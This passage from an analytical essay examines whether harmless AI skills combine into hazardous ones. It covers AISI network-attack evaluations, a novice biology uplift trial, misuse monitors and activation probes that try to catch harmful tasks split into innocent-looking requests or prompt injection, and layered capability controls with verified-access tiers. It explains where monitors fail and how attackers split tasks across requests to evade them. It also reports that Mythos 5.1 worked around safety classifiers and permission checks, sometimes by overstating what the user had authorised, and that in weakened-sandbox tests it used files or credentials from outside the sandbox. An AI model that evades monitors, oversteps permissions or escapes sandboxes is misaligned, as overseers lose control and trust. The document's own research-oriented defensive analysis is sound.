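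These figures are only an illustration, because real steps aren't equally hard. If they were, a model that averaged 16 steps should finish about 22% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. This could be bad luck, since a model with a 22% success rate would fail all ten about 9% of the time. But a few especially hard steps would also explain it, and GLM-5.2's stall suggests that such steps exist.

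A model can also correct its errors. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens on this network, which allows many retries. Suppose a model that completes each step with 90% reliability can always detect a failure and retry the step once, with the same chance of success. Its reliability per step rises to 99%, and its completion rate rises from 3% to about 72%. Recognising and correcting mistakes, which is as useful in ordinary programming as in an attack, can therefore matter more than any specialised skill.

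Retrying a failed step carried unusually little risk in AISI's test because the network had no active defenders and AISI didn't penalise actions that would set off security alerts. In a well-defended network, a failed step could expose the attacker, so the result would be closer to the calculation without retries.

### Finding a route that nobody planned

AISI's experts built the 32-step network around a chain of weaknesses, so they knew that a working combination existed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder test, a network called Zero Energy, whose designers did not know whether one existed. They planted no route through the network and had its security design reviewed. The model has to discover which weaknesses exist and how to combine them.

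Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't interrupted. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. The test was easier than AISI intended because a configuration error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, though no login details.

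GPT-5.6 Sol's failure doesn't seem to come from a general lack of relevant skills. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, evaluated it separately on single tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Irregular used different tasks from AISI, so GPT-5.6 Sol may still have lacked a skill that Zero Energy required. Even so, the results show that a modest difference on single tasks can accompany a very large one on a whole attack. The two models were almost equal at evading detection (51% and 52%), a skill that Zero Energy may not have required.

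The results apply to models with their cyber safeguards switched off. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

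Both networks test whether models can combine skills, but not whether those skills are harmless on their own. AISI's single tasks already involve finding and exploiting weaknesses, and nobody trained these models on data free of security material. A direct test would need a model trained without that material. The filtered biology models of O'Brien and colleagues come closest. They couldn't answer hazardous questions unless the prompt supplied the missing facts, but they were far smaller and answered only short questions.

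### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, someone also has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals and safety training, but no instructions for reaching the goals.

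The trial had five tasks that together modeled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a substantial effect on the core sequence. The researchers had expected about 40% to finish with models and 19% without. At the completion rate they actually saw without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the relative success rate runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut completion by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

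Partial progress gives more information. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the group with models for 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

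The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials for cloning, which a beginner may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show techniques that text can only describe. The need for practical skill didn't block every task, however, as more than half of the people without models learned to grow cells.

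Hong and colleagues tested the tasks separately, so even the people who completed the core sequence hadn't carried out one continuous procedure. The researchers also supplied the laboratory, the materials and some intermediate products. A person working alone would have to obtain these and use the result of each task in the next, so the full procedure would be harder than the trial suggests. But newer models may make fewer mistakes in cloning, and people may get better at using these models.

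### What held each attempt back

Both groups in the biology trial could find most explicit information online, so a model could add little by supplying it. It did help with a form of planning, in that people started tasks and got further. But the trial also shows that one unreliable step can hold back a whole sequence. The models made errors in cloning, where beginners were least able to correct them, and each attempt used up some of the fixed eight weeks.

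The network tests required no physical skill, and a model could act, see the result and try again without human help. Most of the progress during 2026 seems to have come from better planning and reliability over long tasks, since several models were already good at the single tasks AISI and Irregular gave them. These abilities also make a model useful for long programming projects, so a developer could hardly remove them.

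The two cases differ in subject and in who did the work. A model that controlled laboratory equipment might depend less on a beginner's manual skill, though it would still have to wait for cells to grow. A beginner who had to type every command of a network attack might do much worse than a model working alone. How far harmless skills add up therefore depends partly on what the model can operate and how quickly it learns that a step has failed, and tests of its separate skills don't measure either of these.

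## Can monitoring recognise a harmful task when every piece looks harmless?

In AISI's network tests, one model combined all the steps. A user can also combine them, by asking for help with small parts of a task and putting the answers together. Developers try to catch misuse with monitors, which are separate systems that check the messages between users and a model and flag or block whatever looks harmful. But a monitor that assesses each request alone may lack the information that shows the task is harmful, because that information is in other requests or only in the user's plans.

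This problem arises even in a model whose skills share no parts, so training that keeps subjects in separate modules doesn't solve it unless the developer switches off a module that one of the answers needs.

### What one request can reveal

Suppose $H$ means that a user is pursuing a harmful task, and $x$ is a request. Bayes' rule gives the odds of $H$ after a monitor has read $x$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid x)}{P(\text{not } H \mid x)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(x \mid H)}{P(x \mid \text{not } H)}$$

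The last fraction compares how often attackers and ordinary users send this request. If both send it equally often, the fraction is 1 and the request can't help any monitor tell them apart. The same formula applies to a whole history of requests, for which the fraction can be much larger than for any single request.

Suppose a service has a million users, ten of whom are attackers. The attackers' task requires the answers to three questions, each of which one in 100 ordinary users also asks for harmless reasons. About 10,000 ordinary users ask the first question, so only about one in 1,000 of the people who ask it is an attacker. If ordinary users asked each question independently of the others, only about one of them would ask all three. A monitor that looked for the combination would then find about eleven people, ten of them attackers.

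But people's interests aren't independent. If 500 researchers work in a field where all three questions come up, the monitor flags about 511 people, and the ten attackers are only 2% of them. A history of requests helps most when no legitimate job requires the same combination of questions.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case from September 2025 in which a group split its attacks into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes a Chinese state agency sponsored, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity and banned its accounts, but only after some intrusions had succeeded.

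### Remembering earlier requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a monitor with a memory does better than one without. It builds on Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), who showed that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe on its own.

To get questions that were both hard and clearly harmful, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from the WMDP test. They kept a question only if strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused to give it, and weak models without safeguards usually got it wrong. This left 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. A weak model that gathered information from GPT-5 through harmless-looking requests answered 51% correctly. Guessing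 would give about 25%, so GPT-5 did help, but not as much as the rise from 1.3% suggests.

One test of detection used Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Its AUC for ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones was 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It scored 0.71 on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering a harmful request outright. Fine-tuning it on a fifth of the examples raised the scores to 0.76 for split tasks and 0.89 for jailbreaks.

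This test is harder in one respect than classifying ordinary traffic, because the harmless examples were pieces of original WMDP questions, which concern the same dual-use subjects, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising biology. A piece's label also depends on whether the question it came from was refused, so two nearly identical requests can have different labels, and no classifier that reads single requests could get both right.

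Brown and colleagues then tried to identify harmful users instead of harmful requests. The simplest approach gives a classifier the user's latest requests, but it can take fewer than 100 at a time. This worked when about half of an attacker's requests belonged to the harmful task, but failed when long stretches of ordinary use separated them. The researchers' defence scores every request and keeps each user's 30 most suspicious ones, however old they are. A language model is then used to determine from this list whether to block the user. AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the fine-tuned Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B.

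The researchers also varied how much of an attacker's traffic belonged to the harmful task, from one request in ten to one in 4,000. They set each detector to catch 90% of its targets and measured precision, the share of its alerts that were correct. Precision fell from 16% to almost zero for the detector that reads single requests, but stayed between 13% and 19% for the detector with memory.

This steadiness is less impressive than it looks. Harmful requests become rarer in the single-request test, while the share of attackers in the user test seems to stay the same. If user histories had at most 400 requests, as in the main experiment, over 90% of the attackers at the lowest rate would have sent no harmful requests. A detector would have to flag users almost indiscriminately to still catch 90% of them.

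### Catching harm in time

A correct alert can still come too late, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also tests whether monitors flag a task at the right moment. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In one group, a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. Another group uses prompt injection, where the harmful instruction is hidden in outside content that the agent reads, such as an email.

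For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a "harm window". It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes with the action that completes the harmful goal. In one example, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email, and at message 68 it sends off the stolen data. A flag would be too early at message 1 and too late at message 71.

The table shows how well four monitors, all based on the same mid-sized model (Gemma 4 26B), did on split tasks. The researchers allowed each monitor to raise a false alarm on up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

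| What the monitor does | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges its overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts quotes from the conversation, then scores them | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly improved detection, but even the best monitor flagged only half of the harmful transcripts at the right time. Almost all the mistimed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early flag can still prevent the harm, but it interrupts the user before the agent has done anything wrong. The monitor that judges overall intent often flagged the user's message just before the window opened, so its 17% score understates its performance. However,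 the researchers chose the alarm thresholds for the last column using the test data, and timing scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average when they used separate data instead.

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed lightweight sequential monitors, which reread all the requests so far and judge whether together they serve a harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues tested one of these monitor prompts and found that it flagged 94% of the split tasks, but only 14% inside the window. On prompt injection, it did no better than chance (AUC 0.51), while a monitor that judges the agent's current action reached 0.985 on the same transcripts. Judging actions therefore works for both split tasks and prompt injection, while judging the content of requests worked only for split tasks, which the monitor was designed to catch.

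A monitor caught 78% of split tasks from single messages, while Llama Guard did very badly, but the two benchmarks contain different kinds of pieces. Brown and colleagues used short factual questions, while the agents in the transcripts often did something openly harmful, such as sending the fraudulent email, well before they finished. The transcripts therefore don't fully test the case in which every piece looks harmless. They also keep the whole task in one conversation, where it is all available to the monitor.

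A longer history alone may not be enough either. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that just read more history missed the task, and only one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

The monitors were also poor at recognising refusals. The researchers copied the harmful transcripts and changed each copy so that the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done harm. Most versions of the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies. In a real service, these flags would send users to human review for requests the model had already declined.

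All of these transcripts are synthetic. One model wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools, and another marked where the harm began. When the researchers had a different model re-mark 40 of them, the two labelling models chose exactly the same message for only 67.5%, so some apparent errors in timing may be errors in the labels.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

A false alarm rate of 10% is useful for comparing monitors, but it would overwhelm a large service. Suppose that ten of a million conversations are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. The numbers of true and false alerts are

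$$10 \times 0.90 = 9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 999{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 10{,}000$$

Fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real. At a false alarm rate of 10%, there would be about 100,000 false alerts.

A second check can reduce this number. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it leaves about 8 true alerts and 100 false ones, so one alert in 13 is real. But the mistakes probably aren't independent when a user has split a task across conversations, because two checks that read the same single conversation lack the same information.

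Following users over time creates another problem, because false alarms accumulate. If each harmless request has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, a user who sends 100 of them has a

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

chance of causing at least one. A monitor that tracks users therefore can't block everyone with a single alert. It has to weigh the alerts together, which gives an attacker more time.

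### Can internal activity reveal the purpose?

A developer who runs the model can also monitor its internal activity. An activation probe, a small classifier like those used to test RMU, needs very little extra compute because it reads activity that the model computes anyway. To detect harmful tasks made of harmless pieces, it would need to find something in that activity that isn't already apparent from the text.

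Shared subroutines limit what a probe can detect. If a model traces a program the same way whether the user wants to repair a flaw or exploit it, a probe that reads only the components doing the tracing can't distinguish the two cases. This problem is likely to be common if whole components are shared across tasks as widely as the circuit studies suggest. The probe then has to read something else, such as the model's representation of what the user wants, or a combination of activity that rarely occurs in harmless work.

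Even a simple probe can detect some combinations. If two features each add 1 to its score and the threshold is 1.5, it fires only when both are active. But they have to be active at about the same point in the text, so the model must have carried the earlier information forward. It can do this within a conversation, but its activity in a new conversation normally holds no trace of what the user asked before.

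Brown and colleagues mapped Llama 3 8B's internal activity on their requests in two dimensions. Jailbreaks lay near the questions that models refuse, while the pieces of split tasks lay mostly near ordinary WMDP questions that models answer. This result gives no sign that the model represented a purpose the user hadn't revealed, but such maps can distort distances, and a probe might find a difference that the map doesn't show.

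### Probes and classifiers in real services

Anthropic has tested on real traffic a system that combines a probe with a classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in the company's earlier safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's reply, but a reply can look harmless when read without the prompt. The researchers replaced the pair with a whole-exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

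This is a small-scale version of remembering earlier requests, and it seems to have worked. People paid to break the safeguards found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half as many per attempt. The size of the improvement is uncertain because they found only two weaknesses in the new system.

The new classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues added a probe as a first stage. The probe reads activity from every layer and computes a score $z_t$ at each token $t$. During training, the researchers average this score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't cause an alarm:

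$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Each training example has only one label, which shows whether the exchange as a whole is harmful. This causes trouble when a harmful exchange has the same harmless opening as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that opening a 50% chance of harm. The researchers therefore weight the loss at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}$$

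Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without penalty and respond only when the harm appears.

This suits a monitor that checks a reply as the model writes it, but makes the probe poor at detecting tasks split across conversations. If the harmful part comes in another conversation, or in work the user does alone, the probe receives only the harmless part and should let it pass, as it was trained to do.

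In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a whole-exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million. If ten of those million exchanges were harmful and the system caught them all, one flag in 50 would be correct, far better than in the example with a single monitor. The system cost about 3.5% as much to run as the earlier pair of classifiers. In 198,000 attempts to break it, people found one serious weakness.

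Combining the probe with the classifier caught more attacks than using either alone, and their scores on attempted jailbreaks were less closely related than those of two text classifiers. Internal activity therefore seems to provide information beyond the text. However, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which suggests that it partly detects a request's subject rather than its purpose.

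Google DeepMind has a similar system for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind probes that now run in Gemini models. They tested them on two kinds of long conversation about security. In one, the user starts with harmless or ambiguous requests and gradually moves to openly malicious ones. The other develops similarly but never becomes malicious. The table compares the probe they selected with a simpler probe and with two Gemini models that read the prompt text.

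| Monitor | False alarms on short, ordinary requests | False alarms on harmless security conversations | Malicious conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 11% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 20% | 14% |
| Simple probe with a moving average | 1.0% | 75% | 5% |

Among these four monitors, those that missed fewer attacks raised more false alarms on harmless security conversations. The selected probe made different mistakes from the language models but was no better at recognising gradual attacks. The exact false alarm rates are all multiples of 1/61, so the test probably had only 61 harmless conversations, and small differences between the rates mean little.

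These attacks are also presumably easier for the monitors to detect than a task split entirely into harmless requests, because the user eventually makes an openly malicious one.

When Kramár and colleagues set the alarm thresholds, they weighted each kind of mistake by how much it matters: 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security requests. The large weight on ordinary traffic makes sense because attacks are so rare. But security professionals, whose legitimate work most resembles an attack, get the most false alarms. The dual-use problem that makes unlearning damage neighbouring skills therefore also affects monitoring, where it burdens particular users.

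A language model can help with the uncertain cases. The system accepts the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high, and otherwise sends the request to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone while using Flash on about 8% of requests, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report that such a combination can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, presumably by using Flash less often. They say their techniques don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

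A probe can help choose which conversations to check even if it can't recognise a harmful purpose. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. The probes reached an average AUC above 0.91 on realistic data, about as good as medium-sized language models. A similar probe could select conversations for a check that uses more compute and includes a comparison with the user's earlier requests.

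Neither production study tested tasks split across separate conversations. The probes and classifiers could supply the scores for a memory like the one Brown and colleagues built, but if each piece looks harmless, the memory may not keep the requests that make up the harmful task.

### Accounts, providers and privacy

A monitor that tracks each user's history must identify which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues assume that a provider can link all of a user's requests to one account. An attacker could use several accounts, though opening and paying for them takes effort, and switching between them may look suspicious. Brown and colleagues also mention Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups millions of conversations by similarity to reveal coordinated abuse. Clio doesn't rely on all the requests coming from one account, but its developers haven't published figures on how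 well it detects misuse.

A harmful task is harder to detect when it is split across several providers, because each company sees only its own part. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see GTG-1002's use of Claude but not its use of any other model. Companies would have to share information about their users' requests to find such a task, and the early requests would look too harmless to justify sharing.

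Privacy is already a problem within one company. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as a form of surveillance. A monitor that checks single requests can discard each one afterwards, but a monitor with a memory has to keep records about everyone, because no one can tell in advance whose requests will matter. Keeping only each user's 30 most suspicious requests limits how much it stores, but for an innocent doctor or security researcher, those may also be the most sensitive.

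This kind of monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An attacker can use one for the openly harmful parts of a task and send only harmless questions to a monitored service. As open-weight models improve, the attacker may not need the service at all. One large open-weight model answered 73% of Brown and colleagues' harmful biology questions without help. Gathering information from GPT-5 didn't improve that score, so even a perfect monitor on GPT-5 wouldn't have lowered it.

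## Where can control be placed if hazardous and harmless abilities cannot be separated?

A developer who can't separate a hazardous ability from harmless ones inside a model can still decide what text the model learns from, who may use it and what it may do. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available methods into three layers: the training data, the model's weights or internal representations, and the deployed system around the model.

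Capability control here means hard limits that hold in every context. A system under such limits would refuse to give detailed help with making a human pathogen more lethal, no matter who asked. Alignment, by contrast, means training a model to follow human intentions and values. It depends on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as a lesson, for example.

### The three layers

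At the data layer, a developer filters, selects or generates the training text. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that this works only if the developer finds nearly all the text that produces a capability. At the weight layer, the developer can work from a sample of the unwanted behaviour, using refusal training, unlearning or steering of the model's internal activity. These methods often suppress a capability without removing it. The system layer includes the developer's standing instructions to the model, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and restrictions on tools.

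| Layer | What it controls | Effect of shared parts | Effect of composition | Does it survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model can learn | Filtering can withhold rare facts, but harmless text still teaches general skills | The model may infer missing facts or use facts from a prompt | Largely, until someone trains the model on the missing material |
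| Weights or representations | What the trained model knows or tends to do | Changing a shared part can damage harmless abilities | The model may rebuild an ability from what it keeps | Partly, because fine-tuning often restores suppressed abilities |
| Deployed system | Who uses the model, what they receive and what the model can do | The abilities can stay together, but a monitor may not recognise the purpose | The system can check a combined answer or action, but not what users combine elsewhere | No, because users can run the model without it |

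Siddiqui and colleagues recommend using all three layers, so that one can catch what another misses. This helps less when the layers fail for the same reason. For example, a text about a pathogen may be equally useful for a vaccine and a weapon. The developer then has the same trouble deciding whether to filter it from the training data, whether to put it in a forget set and whether to block it in an answer.

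### Removing information doesn't control the output

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that people confuse removing the influence of some training data with stopping a model from producing some kind of output. Suppressing an output can leave the information in the weights. Even if the data's influence is removed, the model may still be able to produce the output, because models generalise.

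In one of their examples, a developer retrains a model without any data about a particular person, but the model still learns from data about similar people. A user then supplies the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something sensitive about her health. The retraining fully meets the strict definition of unlearning, but it doesn't prevent the disclosure.

The developer could remove more data, but it's unclear where to stop. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman may not be enough to prevent a model from drawing him. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue might work, but would ruin many of the model's other abilities. The developer faces the same choice when a hazardous skill is made up entirely of harmless ones.

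This argument shows that removal can't guarantee what a model will output, though removal can still make a large difference. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked the hazardous facts but could still use them when the prompt included them, which is the kind of failure Bogen and colleagues describe.

### When can the system catch a combination?

Siddiqui and colleagues claim that system-level control is the best defence against harmful output that arises from composition. They don't test this, but there is a good reason to expect it in some cases. Filtering and unlearning happen before anyone knows what a model will combine, whereas a classifier can check the finished answer regardless of how the model produced it. If a model works out a hazardous procedure from harmless facts and writes it down, the classifier can block it even if the developer didn't foresee the inference.

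Controlling the combined result only works if that result passes through the system, which it doesn't when a user combines harmless answers elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues argue more generally that suppression can't control what people later do with outputs that seem innocuous.

The claim is therefore strongest when an agent carries out the whole task on the developer's servers, where the system can restrict what the agent does as well as what it writes. It is weakest when a user needs only a few pieces of information and does the rest of the work himself.

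### Limits on users

An identity check changes the prior odds that a user is an attacker, before the monitor reads the request, without changing the model's abilities. In the earlier example, about 500 researchers and ten attackers all ask the same three questions. Suppose a check approves 450 of the researchers and one attacker, so that one in 451 approved users is an attacker. If the developer answers only approved users, she stops nine attackers and turns away 50 researchers. Without the check, she would have to turn away all 500 researchers to stop the attackers.

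Anthropic restricts access to hazardous abilities in its strongest products without separating those abilities from the rest of the model. In June 2026, it began releasing the same model under two names, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable is for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards in some areas and is for selected users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, says that they have identical weights. Fable's additional safeguards block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, though anyone may use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

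The system card also gives a reason to check identity outside the conversation. Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. An attacker can easily type that he has permission to test a network, but faking an organisation's application takes more effort.

In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security work. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética* reports that users at this level still face real-time blocks on actions that could cause physical harm or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware. Members of an earlier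 programme for organisations that protect critical software move to the third level, Specialized Access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The remaining blocks resemble the absolute limits that Siddiqui and colleagues want, but the rest of the scheme depends on who the user is.

OpenAI had made a similar move by April, when Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as focusing less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who gets access. But when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it restricted both the model's abilities and who could use them. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but that OpenAI blocked work such as creating exploits and would give trusted users access later. Forlini's *OpenAI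 to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) attributed the limits to concerns about hacking.

By the end of November, OpenAI was offering that access through Daybreak, its security programme. The table shows some of the rules from OpenAI's help page. "Reduced" means the model refuses less security work than usual.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
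| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

After approval, an administrator still has to enable access for particular people or projects, and users have to switch it on for a request. OpenAI doesn't let approved organisations pass the access on to their customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests from an organisation's software also have to come from listed internet addresses. These rules guard against stolen accounts and careless sharing, which an identity check during the application can't prevent.

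In November, Anthropic relaxed its default safeguards while OpenAI tightened its own. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the more restricted GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that verified US public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service.

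### Limits on actions

A developer can also offer an ability without letting users direct it freely. Claude Security, a product that scans an organisation's code and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos, and business customers can use it without joining the verification programme. Mythos may be able to exploit the flaws it finds, but the product gives customers a narrower service. This restriction would disappear if customers could send Mythos any request they liked.

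Tool permissions apply the same idea to agents. An agent that can read a database but not change it can't delete the records, however many harmless skills it combines. This is an advantage over unlearning, because a developer can block one action without listing every plan that leads to it. But some tools are so general that an agent can use them to do almost anything. If an agent can run any program with unrestricted internet access, blocking its email tool does little to stop it from sending email.

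Permissions can also depend on what the agent has read. Siddiqui and colleagues describe information-flow control, in which a system labels each piece of information and tracks which pieces influence the model's output. A simple version gives each input $x_i$ a trust level $\ell(x_i)$. The output $y$ takes the lowest level among the inputs that influenced it, and the system permits an action $a$ only if that level is at least the required one, $r(a)$:

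$$\ell(y) = \min_i \ell(x_i), \qquad \text{permit } a \text{ only if } \ell(y) \geq r(a)$$

Suppose a user's own instructions have level 2, a stranger's email has level 0 and a bank transfer requires level 2. If the email influences the agent's plan, the system blocks the transfer, even if the model fails to detect the deception. The rule guarantees this outcome if it is correctly enforced, while a classifier can only make it likely.

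The guarantee depends on correct labels, which Siddiqui and colleagues say may be hard to get. Working out which inputs influenced an answer can also take more computation than producing the answer. A system could skip this step by assuming that everything the agent has read influenced the answer, but it would then block many legitimate actions.

This rule mainly protects users from outsiders, because a malicious user's instructions normally have the highest trust level. It also doesn't recognise harmful combinations by itself. A similar rule for secrecy would label a combined document by its most sensitive part, so a document made of three harmless parts would be labelled harmless even if the combination was harmful. The developer has to write a separate rule for any combination that matters, such as one that stops an agent from sending anything out once it has read both private files and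 a stranger's message.

Such rules are easier to list than combinations of skills. Twenty tools form only 190 pairs, compared with the millions of sets of four skills in the earlier calculation. But a harmful sequence may involve more than two tools, or use permitted tools in an unexpected way.

An agent may also get round a restriction. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic says that this and similar conduct occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and served the user's task. In a separate test of more than 1,800 scenarios, Anthropic weakened the sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs, and made most tasks impossible without escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.1 used files or login details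 from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, so it may behave differently outside tests.

OpenAI also tries to reduce this risk through training. It says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This makes violations less likely, but a learned tendency can't replace a permission that the surrounding software enforces.

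### Is removal futile?

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that making a hazardous capability harder to recover is worthwhile in itself, even though they accept that perfect removal is difficult. They are answering the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is too diffuse and interconnected for anyone to remove a hazardous capability without harming general reasoning. An attacker with unlimited resources and full access to the weights and training data might still recover the capability, but most realistic attackers don't have these.

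How well this reply works depends on who would cause the harm. If added difficulty stops 95 of 100 attackers, but the other five would have caused half of the damage, it prevents only half of the damage. The state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in 2025 had resources that most attackers lack. Siddiqui and colleagues do not estimate how many attackers a given level of difficulty would deter or how dangerous those attackers are.

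It also matters whether every attacker has to do the work of getting around a control. With an open-weight model, one person can restore the missing capability and publish the result, so others can use it with almost no effort. On a hosted service, each attacker has to get past the safeguards, and the developer can fix a weakness after finding it. The argument that controls deter misuse by making it harder is therefore more convincing for hosted services. For open-weight models, restoring the capability would have to be hard enough to deter even the most capable attacker who is willing to share the result.

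Making attacks harder doesn't prevent damage to other abilities, which is also part of the objection. This concern seems overstated for rare facts, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered out hazardous biology without a measurable loss of unrelated abilities. It is more convincing for general skills such as tracing programs.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

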